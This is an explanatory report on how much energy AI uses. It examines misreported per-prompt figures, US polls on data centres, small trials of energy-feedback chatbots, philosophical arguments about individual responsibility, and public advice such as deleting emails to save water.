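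Comparing AI use with flights adds uncertainty because the flight's emissions are also an estimate. In February 2025, a LinkedIn post claimed that using GPT-4 ten times a day for a year emits as much as a flight from New York to Paris. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* repeated the calculation with the same online tool. The result was 992 kg of emissions a year for ten short conversations a day, and 124 kg for ten daily requests to write a tweet. Five flight calculators gave between 322 and 1,000 kg for the flight. Depending on which figures the writer picks, a year of use could equal an eighth of a flight or three flights.

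The flight comparison was also not like for like, since the GPT-4 estimate included making the equipment and the 322 kg for the flight covered only fuel. The tool's estimate for a single tweet was 55 Wh, about 180 times Epoch AI's estimate that month for a longer answer from the newer GPT-4o. The post's author had called the calculation imperfect, but Science Feedback warns that such caveats easily disappear when others share the claim.

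Дорошенко's Ukrainian news article *ШІ працює вхолосту?* ("Is AI running idle?") makes two more errors in presenting Hausfather's estimates for his coding agents. It reports that 96% of resources go to re-reading the model's own memory, but Hausfather's 96% is a share of tokens, and by his central estimate re-reading takes only about two-thirds of the electricity. The title also suggests that the agent is idle while it re-reads, when re-reading is part of its work.

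Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* gives Hausfather's energy use per prompt as 150 kWh instead of 150 Wh, which is 1,000 times too high. At that rate, his 1,138 prompts would have used 171 MWh in eight weeks, as much as 16 average US households use in a year. A careful reader could find the error from the article's other figures. It gives 0.24 Wh for a Gemini prompt and reports that Hausfather's prompts used 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query, which works out to 144 Wh each. It also compares his use to running an electric dryer for a year.

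## What do people believe, and does information change it?

Polls in the United States show that many people worry about AI's effect on the environment and that most oppose new data centres near their homes. There is much less evidence on whether people know how much energy AI uses, or whether telling them changes what they think or do.

### Polls about an industry

Four large US polls since September 2025 cover AI's environmental impact or data centres. The polling centre AP-NORC (2025) asked about AI as an industry. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's first survey on data centres. Gallup (2026) interviewed people by telephone. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) describes a mostly online survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy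 Center.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question, slightly shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2025, 3,154 adults | How concerned are you about the environmental impacts of the AI industry? | 41% extremely or very concerned, 30% somewhat |
| Gramlich and colleagues | January 2026, 8,512 adults | Are data centres mostly good or bad for the environment? | 39% bad, 4% good |
| Gallup | March 2026, 1,000 adults | How much do you personally worry about the environmental impact of AI data centres? | 46% a great deal, 24% a fair amount |
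| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June and July 2026, 1,320 adults | Do you support or oppose new data centres in your area? | 61% oppose, 14% support |

None of these questions is about the respondent's own use of AI. Gallup's includes the word "personally", but it is about worry over data centres.

AP-NORC asked the same question about three other industries. Only 29% were extremely or very concerned about meat production, 29% about cryptocurrencies and 23% about air travel, although meat production and air travel cause more emissions than AI by most estimates. AP-NORC's *Americans Express Higher Levels of Concern Over AI’s Environmental Impact* (2025) shows a smaller gap between AI and other industries when milder concern is included, with 72% at least somewhat concerned about AI, compared with about 65% for meat production and 64% for air travel. AI stands out mainly for strong concern,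 with 24% choosing "extremely concerned", compared with 11% for meat production and 8% for air travel. Respondents may also have been thinking of water use or future growth, which a comparison of today's emissions leaves out.

Pew found that 39% of all adults thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, but that share includes the quarter who had heard nothing about them. Among people who had heard of them, the share was 53% (Pew Research Center, 2026, detailed results). Both figures are correct, but the survey can look much more or less negative depending on which one an article quotes.

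People who had heard more about data centres viewed them more negatively. Of those who had heard a lot, 63% thought data centres were bad for the environment, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little. News coverage may have made people more critical, or people who were already worried may have followed the news more closely, and we cannot tell which from a single survey. Answers also differed by age and party. Among adults under 30, 54% thought data centres were bad for the environment, compared with 26% of those aged 65 or over. The figures were 50% for Democrats and 31% for Republicans.

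The choice of answers offered can change a result even more. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while the Annenberg centre found only 49% opposed in its February and March survey. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed new data centres, but Gallup offered no middle option. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's, so the two polls probably measured much the same opinion.

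Opposition to local data centres then rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed about the same (42% and 39%). Among people who used AI often, 29% expected a negative effect, compared with 54% of people who never used it. But opposition to local data centres was nearly as common among frequent users (60%) as among non-users (64%).

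Electricity is only one reason for this opposition. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a follow-up survey in which opponents explained their views in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named energy and 18% who named water. About a fifth mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher bills.

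In a Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025, about two-thirds expected a local data centre to raise electricity prices, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). However, concern about quality of life was twice as important as concern about prices in explaining whether people supported one. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, says in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that people judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects. A lower estimate of the energy used per query would not address objections to noise or traffic.

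### Concern about personal use

Surveys about people's own habits are rarer and weaker. KTVZ's *We feel guilty about our digital habits. So why won’t we change?* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults for Airedale by Modine, a company that makes cooling equipment for data centres. Respondents scored an average of 36 out of 100 on the company's "Digital Guilt Index". The index covers streaming and scrolling as well as chatbots, so it does not measure feelings about AI alone.

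Fewer people mention the environment when they aren't asked about it. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 11.6% of participants raised environmental concerns when they discussed the impact of generative AI, compared with the 72% who told AP-NORC they were at least somewhat concerned. The samples differ, but some of the gap probably comes from the question, because people who rarely think about an issue can still be concerned about it when a pollster names it.

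Americans have also become less likely to hold individuals responsible for addressing climate change in general. In AP-NORC polls, the share who said individuals had a great deal or a lot of responsibility fell from 50% in 2019 to 31% in 2025. The share who said this about the federal government fell only from 64% to 60%. In 2025, 58% said it about large businesses. A person can therefore be very concerned about AI's environmental impact and see no reason to send fewer prompts.

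### Do people know how much energy AI uses?

For *From Perception to Action* (2026), Patkar, Rani and colleagues surveyed 77 people in March and April 2025. While 94.8% said they were at least somewhat aware of AI's energy use, the researchers concluded that 88.3% misjudged it. They recruited respondents through mailing lists, LinkedIn and emails, and about two-thirds worked in research, education or software, so the survey gives little indication of what the general public knows.

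The 88.3% figure is also doubtful, because the answers that Patkar and colleagues treat as correct depend on contested estimates. For example, they asked how much energy a ChatGPT query uses compared with a Google search. Of the 77 people, 37 said five times as much, 25 said ten times, 6 said twice, 2 said the same, 2 said less, and 5 did not know.

Patkar and colleagues say a ChatGPT query actually uses nearly ten times as much energy as a search, based on 0.30 to 0.40 Wh for the query and 0.04 Wh for the search. If a search uses 0.3 Wh, Google's own figure from 2009, the best answer would be "the same". The 25 people who answered "ten times" may simply have remembered the comparison that most news articles about ChatGPT's energy use repeated that spring.

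The researchers do not explain how they counted the 88.3%, which is 68 people. Exactly 68 people answered "twice", "five times" or "ten times", so the figure may come from this question. If so, the researchers would have counted "ten times" as wrong, although it is close to their own answer. They would also not have counted as wrong the four people who said "the same" or "less", whose answers were further from it.

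Another question asked how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as one full charge of an iPhone 14. Patkar and colleagues give 30 to 40 as the correct answer, which implies about 12 Wh per charge. Dividing 12 Wh by each answer gives the energy per prompt that it implies:

| Prompts per charge | People | Implied energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 0.6 Wh |
| 50 | 19 | 0.24 Wh |
| 100 | 20 | 0.12 Wh |
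| 1,000 | 16 | 0.012 Wh |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.0012 Wh |

The researchers count all these answers as wrong. But an answer of 50 prompts matches Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt, and 20 matches Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh. Nearly half of the respondents therefore gave an answer that agrees with a published figure for a chatbot prompt, though not for ChatGPT specifically.

The 21 people who answered 1,000 or 10,000 clearly underestimated the energy per prompt, by a factor of at least 20 on any of these figures. Someone who believed the old figure of 3 Wh should have answered four prompts, but nobody gave an answer below 20, perhaps because the survey did not offer one. The survey is good evidence that estimates vary enormously, even in a technical group that considers itself informed, but not that nearly nine in ten are wrong.

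People also misjudge more familiar uses of energy. In *Public perceptions of energy consumption and savings*, Attari, DeKay and colleagues (2010) asked 505 Americans to estimate the energy that household and transport activities use or save. Across 15 activities, their estimates were too low by a factor of 2.8 on average. Participants slightly overestimated the figures for low-energy activities and greatly underestimated those for high-energy ones.

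If the same pattern applies to AI, people would tend to overestimate the energy used by a short text answer and underestimate the energy used by a video or a long job by a coding agent. The iPhone question does not clearly support this, because more than a quarter of the respondents greatly underestimated an ordinary prompt. However, they were estimating a number of prompts rather than an amount of energy, and may have chosen a large number because a single prompt seems trivial. Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample to estimate the energy of a text query, an agent task and a video on the same scale.

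### Does the choice of measure change opinions?

To test how the two measures affect people's views of AI, researchers could randomly assign people to read about the energy used by one query, the yearly total for data centres, both figures or neither. They could then compare the groups' concern about their own use, support for new data centres and estimates of AI's share of electricity. No published experiment appears to have done this. The per-query figure plausibly reassures people and the yearly total alarms them, but nobody knows how strong any such effect is or whether it lasts.

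The group that reads neither figure is essential because people's answers can change for other reasons, such as thinking about the subject for the first time. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment with such a group. The experiment is about which personal actions reduce emissions most, and it compares people who talk to a chatbot, people who search the web and people who do neither. A similar design would work for beliefs about AI's own energy use.

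The closest evidence is about energy labels. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two fictional language models and then use the one they chose. One model had five stars for performance and the other had three. A randomly selected group also saw energy grades, F for the stronger model and B for the weaker one, on a label like those on refrigerators in Europe. Of the people who saw the grades, 39.3% chose the weaker model, compared with 4.7% of those who did not.

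The effect is large, and the random assignment makes it likely that the label caused it. But the task took participants only about ten minutes and did not affect their own work. The effect was also stronger among people who cared more about the environment.

A letter grade shows which model is more efficient, but not whether the difference is 0.01 Wh or 10 Wh. Participants could not tell whether their choice would save a meaningful amount of electricity, so the experiment does not show how they would react to a figure such as 0.3 Wh. Both options secretly ran the same model, so their choice saved no electricity.

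Klesel and Messer suggest that public discussion of the two measures could change how well labels work. People who read that their own prompts use a lot of energy may feel that choosing an efficient model makes a difference, while people who read that one person's effect is negligible may ignore the label. The researchers did not test either possibility.

The label may also have worsened some users' experience. Among those who saw it, people who chose the efficient model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, although everyone actually used the same model. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning that people experienced lower quality because they expected it. That is a reasonable explanation, but participants chose their own option, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Randomly assigning people to each option would test the explanation better.

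Advocacy groups have also tested how different descriptions of data centres affect support, although they have a stake in the results. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) reports that support exceeds opposition by 25 percentage points for data centres that run on clean energy, while opposition exceeds support by 16 points for those that run on fossil fuels. Changing the power source in the description therefore shifts net support by 41 points, and neither description includes a figure for the amount of energy used.

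The Rainey Center reports that net support rose by 31 points after it told voters that modern data centres recycle their water for up to a decade. It concludes that opposition rests on misinformation, but the result does not establish that, because a true statement in favour of data centres can change minds even if people's earlier beliefs were also true. A statement about new gas turbines might lower support among the same voters.

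Both results suggest that many people do not hold fixed views about data centres. They do not show which of the two energy measures is more persuasive, because neither group compared them.

### Trials with chatbot users

Concern about AI does not necessarily affect how much people use it. The workshop paper *Towards Sustainable AI* (2026) notes that nobody has quantified how AI's environmental impact influences people's decision to use it. In Patkar and colleagues' survey, 68.8% of respondents liked the idea of an energy-efficient chatbot mode, but only 39.0% would choose an efficient model if it performed worse, and 29.9% supported energy-based limits on use.

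Patkar and colleagues then built a chatbot with three modes, which ran a large, a medium and a very small OpenAI model. It displayed an energy estimate before and after each prompt, along with running totals and comparisons such as charging a phone. Eleven people from the researchers' personal and professional networks sent it 278 prompts over five days.

The participants used the most efficient mode for 55.8% of their prompts. All the prompts together used an estimated 165 Wh, 46.8% less than the estimated 309 Wh they would have used if everyone had always chosen the highest-performance mode. The participants did not write shorter prompts, so the whole saving comes from their choice of mode.

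The researchers did not measure how much energy the participants used before the trial, so the 46.8% is not a reduction from that level. Some participants might have used a smaller model for many questions anyway, which would make the true saving smaller. The researchers also calculated the energy figures rather than measuring them, assuming that a token takes 2% as much energy in the efficient mode as in the high-performance mode. They based this assumption on published differences in computing costs. If the true ratio were higher, the saving would be smaller.

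Participants seem to have kept the high-performance mode for their longest tasks. About a quarter of the prompts used it, and they accounted for 89% of the estimated energy, at about 2.1 Wh each. The other prompts would have used only about 0.8 Wh each in that mode. Three heavy users accounted for 77% of the group's energy, so the result depends largely on what those three people were doing that week.

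The percentage saving is large because the participants' starting energy use was small. The estimated saving of 145 Wh is about 2.6 Wh per person per day, or roughly 0.01% of an average US household's electricity use. Over the five days, all 11 participants together saved about as much as one of Zeke Hausfather's prompts to a coding agent uses on average.

The participants' average energy awareness score rose from 3.27 to 4.44 out of 5, but two of them did not answer on the last day. The researchers also asked everyone about energy every evening, which alone could have raised awareness or encouraged people to choose the mode they thought the researchers wanted.

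Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *GPTFootprint*, tested a browser extension that adds a panel to ChatGPT. The panel converts the user's energy and water use into hours of a light bulb and cups of water, and gives a score out of 100 that falls with each query. A pop-up suggests a break after every seven queries. Nine university students used it for a week, and Graves and colleagues compared their number of queries with the week before:

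| Students | Week before | Week with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose use fell | 63 | 52 |
| One whose use stayed the same | 7 | 7 |
| Four whose use rose | 43 | 75 |
| All nine | 113 | 134 |

The total number of queries rose by 19%, but two students account for more than the whole increase. One went from 42 queries to 51 while applying for jobs, and another went from 1 to 16 because of necessary writing. The other seven sent three fewer queries in total. Two of those seven had sent none in the week before, so their use could not fall.

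The extension assumed the old figure of 2.9 Wh per query, so it probably showed the students a much larger impact than they had. Even so, their total use did not fall. Several felt guilty but wrote that ChatGPT was too useful to give up. Three wrote that their own use made little difference to the total, but two of them sent fewer queries than before.

Familiar units did not always make the amounts easier to judge. One student wrote that the panel showed "more water than I drink in a regular basis". The student's 29 queries that week came to about half a litre at the extension's rate of 16.9 millilitres per query. A participant in Patkar and colleagues' trial, by contrast, said that energy figures alone did not help much and that something more emotional was needed.

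A larger study also found no clear link between feedback and careful use, though it relied on self-reports. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 116 people at a German university who used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot, which shows how much of the user's monthly token allowance is left. Users did not report paying significantly more attention to sustainability with the university's chatbot than with ChatGPT, after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. A token allowance is a less direct reminder than an energy figure, and the two chatbots also differed in other ways.

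### What nine or eleven people can show

Small trials can show whether people understand a display, which parts annoy them and why they ignore it. After early tests, for example, Graves and colleagues replaced much of their text with pictures and showed the pop-up less often. Small trials can also suggest hypotheses for larger studies to test, such as that people will switch to a smaller model more readily than they will stop asking questions.

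The GPTFootprint trial does not give a reliable average effect. Students sent 2.3 more queries each on average, but individual changes ranged from 5 fewer to 15 more. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from about 3 fewer to 7 more. The students had sent an average of 12.6 queries each in the week before, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of more than half.

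Even this wide range covers only chance differences between students, not deadlines, holidays or other events that affect everyone in the same week. Without a second group that used ChatGPT without the extension, nobody can tell whether the students would have sent 100 queries or 170 that week. The extension could have reduced their use even though the total rose.

The students' results also give a rough idea of how large a better study would need to be. Suppose researchers randomly give the extension to half of a group, and it reduces queries by 10%. If weekly use varies as much as it did among these nine students, the study would need about 400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

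## What follows for individual responsibility and awareness campaigns?

An awareness campaign that changes people's habits does little good if those habits use hardly any electricity. Writers on AI's energy use disagree about which habits are worth changing and whether users should be the ones to change.

### Is ordinary chatbot use worth worrying about?

Andy Masley and the data scientist Hannah Ritchie argue that people should stop feeling guilty about ordinary chatbot use. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley estimates that one prompt emits 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide, about 1/150,000 of the average American's daily emissions. His figure covers more than Google's because it includes shares of the emissions from training, making the chips and sending the data. At that rate, 15 prompts a day would emit 1.5 kg a year, less than 0.01% of the average American's 18 tonnes.

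Masley also argues that worry about chatbots distracts from larger sources of emissions, such as flights, cars and meat. In Sustainability by Numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, Ritchie admits to having felt guilty about using AI and suspects that many people judge others for it. In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley describes people who wanted to buy chatbot access for large organisations but were refused because of the impact of individual prompts. These accounts don't show that people who worry about chatbots do less about flights or heating, and some may act on both.

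One objection is that any activity looks negligible if the unit is small enough. Masley equates a prompt with driving a car four feet. That distance is negligible, but driving is a large part of many people's emissions because they drive thousands of miles. Annual totals are a fairer test, and they are small for casual chatbot use but not for heavy use of agents. Zeke Hausfather's coding agents would emit about 370 kg a year by his central estimate. Masley writes that being vegan has the same climate impact as sending a million fewer prompts a year, which is 280 kg at 0.28 grams each, so by that comparison Hausfather's agent use would more than cancel the saving.

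Masley's advice changes when AI tasks use more energy. *MIT Technology Review* described a day of AI use with 15 questions, ten images and three short videos, which together took 2.9 kWh. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley points out that the videos accounted for 98% of this, and therefore suggests holding off on AI video until better figures are available. Masley also objects that the example would make readers feel guilty about the questions as well.

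### Do small uses add up?

A reader commenting on Ritchie's article compares AI to fast fashion, where one person's purchases make little difference but everyone's together do. If 100 million people each sent ten fewer prompts a day, at 0.28 grams per prompt, they would avoid about 102,000 tonnes of emissions a year, but only about 1 kg per person. The total saving would be about the same if just one in a thousand of them cut their emissions by a tonne instead.

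Masley answers that adding more people raises the total for chatbots and for everything else in the same proportion. If chatbot use is a tiny share of the average user's emissions, it is also a tiny share of all users' combined emissions. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to the prompts that people send themselves. Most of AI's electricity goes to other work, such as training and business use.

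The same comment argues that using AI signals demand, which encourages companies to build more. This is plausible if the use lasts, but much of the use that companies count is not a free choice. Belshaw's *Oh I’m using more energy. I should really try to reduce it* criticises Masley for overlooking that companies add AI to so many products that people are almost forced to use it. Someone who gives up ChatGPT will still get AI summaries in Google searches. This weakens both Masley's focus on personal choice and the case for blaming users. Belshaw wants governments to regulate large technology companies instead.

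Other critics worry that small per-query figures protect companies from scrutiny. Kolasi argues that people see AI as a product when they should see it as an industry. People see a chatbot's answer on their screen but not the mines, factories and power stations behind it. The *MIT Technology Review* article argued that scolding individuals and comparing AI with bigger polluters both "dodge the point", because governments and companies make the decisions that matter.

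Masley replies that a person can correct a mistake about personal use and also support much stricter regulation of AI companies. That is a good defence of an independent writer, but it works less well for OpenAI and Google, which reassure customers about single prompts without publishing how much of their electricity goes to each kind of work. A message can cover both individual use and AI's wider energy use. The ITU, for example, describes typical chatbot use as negligible "so far" and then warns against ignoring the wider use.

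### Does an imperceptible contribution create a duty?

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to drive a fuel-hungry car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He finds that none of the moral principles he considers shows that it is. A central reason is that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any harm from climate change, since the same floods and heatwaves would happen without it. He still thinks people have a duty to press their governments to act. If he is right about the drive, the same reasoning applies to an AI prompt, which causes far lower emissions.

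Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that a small chance of a large effect can be enough to make an act wrong. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads the butcher to order another 25 birds. Customers do not know whose purchase will do this, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken. An extra query can work the same way, because it has a small chance of making a company add a machine.

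Mark Budolfson (2019) replies in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw food away and producers hold stocks, so one purchase may be much less likely to change production than Kagan's example suggests. The AI industry has slack too, since companies order chips long in advance.

Julia Nefsky (2011), in a reply to Kagan, doubts that there is always a trigger. In one example, a thousand people each increase a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Kagan thinks that at least one of these increases must make a noticeable difference. Nefsky argues that there may be no such increase. If she is right, expected effects cannot explain why each person acts wrongly.

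Even if Kagan is right, the strength of the duty depends on the size of the expected harm. John Nolt (2011), in *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, makes a crude estimate that one average American's emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two future people. By Masley's figures, 80 years of those emissions equal about 4.4 billion prompts. The expected harm then depends heavily on the kind of use:

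| Use over 50 years | Share of lifetime emissions | Expected number of people seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 chatbot prompts a day | 0.006% | 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 8,000 |
| Agents at Hausfather's rate | 1.25% | 1 in 80 to 1 in 40 |

Nolt's estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, and both rows assume that emissions per prompt stay at today's level for 50 years. The roughly 200-fold difference between the rows is more reliable. For casual use, even a modest benefit from the answers could outweigh the expected harm. Heavy agent use needs a better reason, such as useful work, but so do many other activities with similar emissions.

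### The personal carbon footprint

In 2004, the oil company BP put a carbon footprint calculator on its website, then ran advertisements asking people about their own footprints. The idea grew out of academic work on ecological footprints, but BP helped make the phrase "carbon footprint" familiar. Its campaign drew attention to how customers drove and heated their homes, and away from the oil and gas the company sold them. People who object to blaming AI users often have this history in mind.

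The comparison with BP applies better to campaigns that ask people to cut their AI use than to the AI companies' own figures. BP encouraged customers to think that their emissions were worth reducing, while Google and OpenAI tell customers that a prompt uses very little energy. But all three companies direct attention to the customer's share and away from their own totals.

Some evidence suggests that small personal or household measures can reduce support for larger policies. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also support a scheme that signed households up for green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained that the scheme would achieve little and the tax would cost people little. The experiments were not about AI,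 but they give campaigns a reason to state how much energy their advice would save. Otherwise, people may think that shorter chats can replace decisions about power stations.

Footprint calculators can also help people see their AI use in proportion. In *Impacts of GenAI on the environment*, part of an online course, the University of Southampton directs people to a calculator from the conservation group WWF and asks them to think about its questions. Someone who has just answered questions about food, travel and heating is less likely to think that a few prompts are the main problem.

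### Heavy users and clean electricity

Hausfather, writing in The Climate Brink, rejects both guilt and abstinence, although his own use is considerable. He recommends not using agents frivolously and sending simple tasks to smaller models. Using a tool that infers energy from prices, he estimates that smaller models use 5 to 7 times less energy per token than the largest ones. But he does not expect restraint by a small group of heavy users to change total energy use.

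He does not expect efficiency to reduce the total either. AI chips can do about 150 times as much computing per joule as in 2016, but AI's electricity use has still grown. He thinks clean electricity matters most, because running the same work on a mostly clean grid would cut his emissions by about 90%.

Hausfather may underestimate how much energy restraint can save when employers are involved. One engineer who switches to a smaller model saves little, but a company that makes it the default for 10,000 employees could save thousands of times as much. Heavy users are also likely to become more common as AI agents spread.

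Emissions would fall by the full 90% only if the data centre's demand led to new clean generation. Hausfather points out that nearly three-quarters of the on-site generation planned for US data centres would instead burn natural gas.

### Can users choose without better data?

Luccioni and colleagues argue that users cannot make informed choices while companies keep their energy data secret. They examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply. Of the 20 most used models on OpenRouter in May 2025, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had such figures.

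One recommendation is that organisations ask for standard energy data when they buy AI services and write this requirement into contracts. Public bodies should require the data for every AI purchase. Governments could go further and bar companies that do not disclose their data from public funding or stock markets.

Masley replies that outsiders already know enough to judge ordinary chatbot use. Suppose Microsoft and OpenAI had 800,000 chips, each drawing 700 watts all day, and used them only for a billion ChatGPT prompts a day. Each prompt would then use 13.4 Wh. Masley calls this an upper limit, but it leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling, so the true limit is higher. With Epoch AI's figure of 1,500 watts per chip, the result would be about 29 Wh. Even then, 15 prompts a day would add only 1.5% to an average US household's electricity use.

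Casual users therefore don't need more data to decide whether to ask a question. Organisations that run AI agents need more data because their energy estimates can change several-fold depending only on what they assume about cached tokens. Regulators and grid planners mainly need to know how much electricity data centres use in total and where they use it, which energy labels on models do not show.

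### Who can save the most?

AI companies' decisions affect far more electricity than any user's habits. The Bennett School (2025) at the University of Cambridge writes that developers could cut the electricity used for training by two-thirds, but believe they cannot spare the time in a race with competitors. If so, appeals to individual companies may not be enough, and a rule that applied to all of them would work better.

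The table compares four decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it | Electricity saved |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up 15 short questions a day for a year | Casual user | 1.6 kWh |
| Moving half of a heavy user's agent work for a year to a model that needs a sixth of the energy | User or employer | 460 kWh |
| Training a model like Grok 4 with two-thirds less electricity | AI company | 207 million kWh |
| Lowering PUE from 1.45 to 1.09 for a year, where the computers draw 100 megawatts | Data-centre operator | 315 million kWh |

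The training figure assumes that Grok 4 could also achieve the Bennett School's two-thirds saving, which nobody has shown. An operator may not be able to reach Google's PUE of 1.09 in an old building or a hot climate. Still, about 190 million casual users would have to stop asking questions for a year to match the saving from that one data centre.

Public awareness can still be useful. Innes, in *Academics should not feel guilty about AI use’s environmental impact*, argues that it helps people to put pressure on institutions, while blaming individuals "misses the point entirely". Sinnott-Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion about driving. Voters can influence planning rules and electricity tariffs, and employees can influence what their organisation buys. These decisions can affect far more electricity than one person's prompts.

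### Engineers' advice to think before prompting

In November 2024, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, warned the public about "flippant" use of chatbots. The IET's *Simplistic searches on Large Language Models bad for the environment* (2024) reports that 16% of 2,000 people surveyed were aware of the environmental impact of large language models. The IET advised people to ask whether they needed a chatbot, to use a search engine for simple questions, and to write detailed prompts to avoid having to try again.

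The advice relied on the old figure of 2.9 Wh per query and on the claim that a 100-word request uses just over half a litre of water. *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) reports that the researcher behind the water figure no longer accepts it. Masley's own estimate, based on Google's data, is about 2 millilitres, including water used at power stations. Other models may use more.

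The IET calculated that if all 9.7 million Londoners asked ChatGPT to write one email, this would use 4.9 million litres of water, enough to fill seven swimming pools. At 2 millilitres per email, the total would be about 19,500 litres, or 3% of one pool.

Another of the IET's comparisons is wrong in the opposite direction. It equates the 1,300 MWh used to train GPT-3 with 1.6 million hours of Netflix, which implies 0.8 kWh per hour. With the IEA's figure of 0.077 kWh per hour, the same energy would equal 17 million hours.

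Not asking an AI a simple question saves a fraction of a watt-hour, so the IET's main advice is out of proportion to its effect. The survey also found that 60% of people would use AI less if they knew about its "significant" energy use, but that question assumes the use is significant. In April 2025, the IET's *Tread carefully with AI trends* repeated the water figure in a warning about AI-generated pictures of dolls, although the figure was for text.

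The IET also proposed bronze, silver and gold ratings for new data centres. These fit the scale of the problem much better because they target the people who design and approve the buildings.

### Shorter prompts or more detailed ones?

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), from the United Nations University's institute for water, environment and health (UNU-INWEH), gives different advice. It encourages people to avoid using AI unnecessarily, choose the smallest model that can do the task, and write concise prompts, according to Chua's *AI data centres’ electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report* (2026).

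The IET asked users to include as much detail as possible in their prompts. For an ordinary question, the evidence favours this advice, because a model uses far less energy to read a few extra words than to write a second answer. Asking for a short answer would save more energy than shortening the prompt. Concise instructions are more useful for agents, because the model processes them again at every step.

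Choosing a smaller model is good advice for heavy users, but it saves casual users very little energy. Chua also reports that everyday queries account for 80% to 90% of data centres' energy use, and that ChatGPT prompts use 383 GWh a year. But 383 GWh is less than 0.1% of the electricity data centres used in 2025, so chatbot queries cannot account for most of it. The 80% to 90% figure may be an estimate of how much AI computing goes to inference of all kinds. Readers who take it as the share used by everyday queries will greatly overestimate how much energy they could save by asking fewer questions.

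### A warning to British businesses

In August 2026, Uswitch Business Energy, which compares energy tariffs for companies, estimated that British workers send 22 million AI prompts every working day. According to Kobie (2026), in *How much electricity are your workers chewing through with AI*, Uswitch combined its own data with survey results. About 32% of workers use AI at work, and Uswitch assumed that each sends two prompts a day. Kobie writes that this is "starting to build up to serious electricity usage".

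Whether it is serious depends on what the prompts ask for:

| If every prompt is | Energy per working day | Per worker who uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| A short question at 0.3 Wh | 6.6 MWh | 0.6 Wh |
| An agent task at 150 Wh | 3,300 MWh | 300 Wh |

The tasks Kobie mentions include writing emails, automating office work and analysing data, so the true figure is probably between the two. If most prompts are short questions, they use about as much electricity as 230 average US households, which is very little for a whole country's workforce. A manager who wants to reduce the company's electricity use would learn more by finding out which employees run agents than by counting everyone's prompts.

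### Deleting emails during a drought

In July 2025, the Environment Agency, the regulator for England, was advising people to delete old emails to save water, according to ISPreview's *Environment Agency Recommends Deleting OLD Emails to Save Water* (2025). The UK government's *National Drought Group meets to address “nationally significant” water shortfall* (2025) repeated the advice a month later. This press release lists deleting emails and pictures alongside taking shorter showers and fixing a leaking toilet, which can waste 200 to 400 litres a day, but it gives no estimate of the water saved by deleting emails.

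Masley, in *Contra the UK government, please don't delete your old photos and emails*, made one:

1. A large hard drive draws 5.5 watts and stores 18 terabytes, so a kilowatt-hour stores about 370 gigabytes for a year.
2. Data centres usually keep three copies, which brings an average email to 177 kilobytes.
3. A kilowatt-hour therefore stores about 2.1 million emails for a year.
4. A typical data centre uses 1.8 litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, so a litre is enough for about 1.2 million emails.

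Masley gives 2.1 million emails per litre, but apparently left out the last step of the calculation for emails, though not for photos. With that step included, someone would have to delete about 130 billion emails, rather than Masley's 200 billion or more, to save as much water in a year as fixing one toilet would.

*UK Advice to Delete Emails for Water Conservation Draws Backlash* (Jackson, 2025) uses a much higher estimate of the electricity needed to store an email. Even with that estimate, it would take nearly 9 billion deleted emails to match the toilet.

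The saving could be zero, because a drive uses almost the same power when it holds less data. Searching for old emails also uses electricity, and the data centre may be in a country without a drought. Ireland's water company, Uisce Éireann, did not adopt the advice. It told The Journal that data centres often use air cooling or recycled water, and it recommended ordinary measures such as shorter showers.

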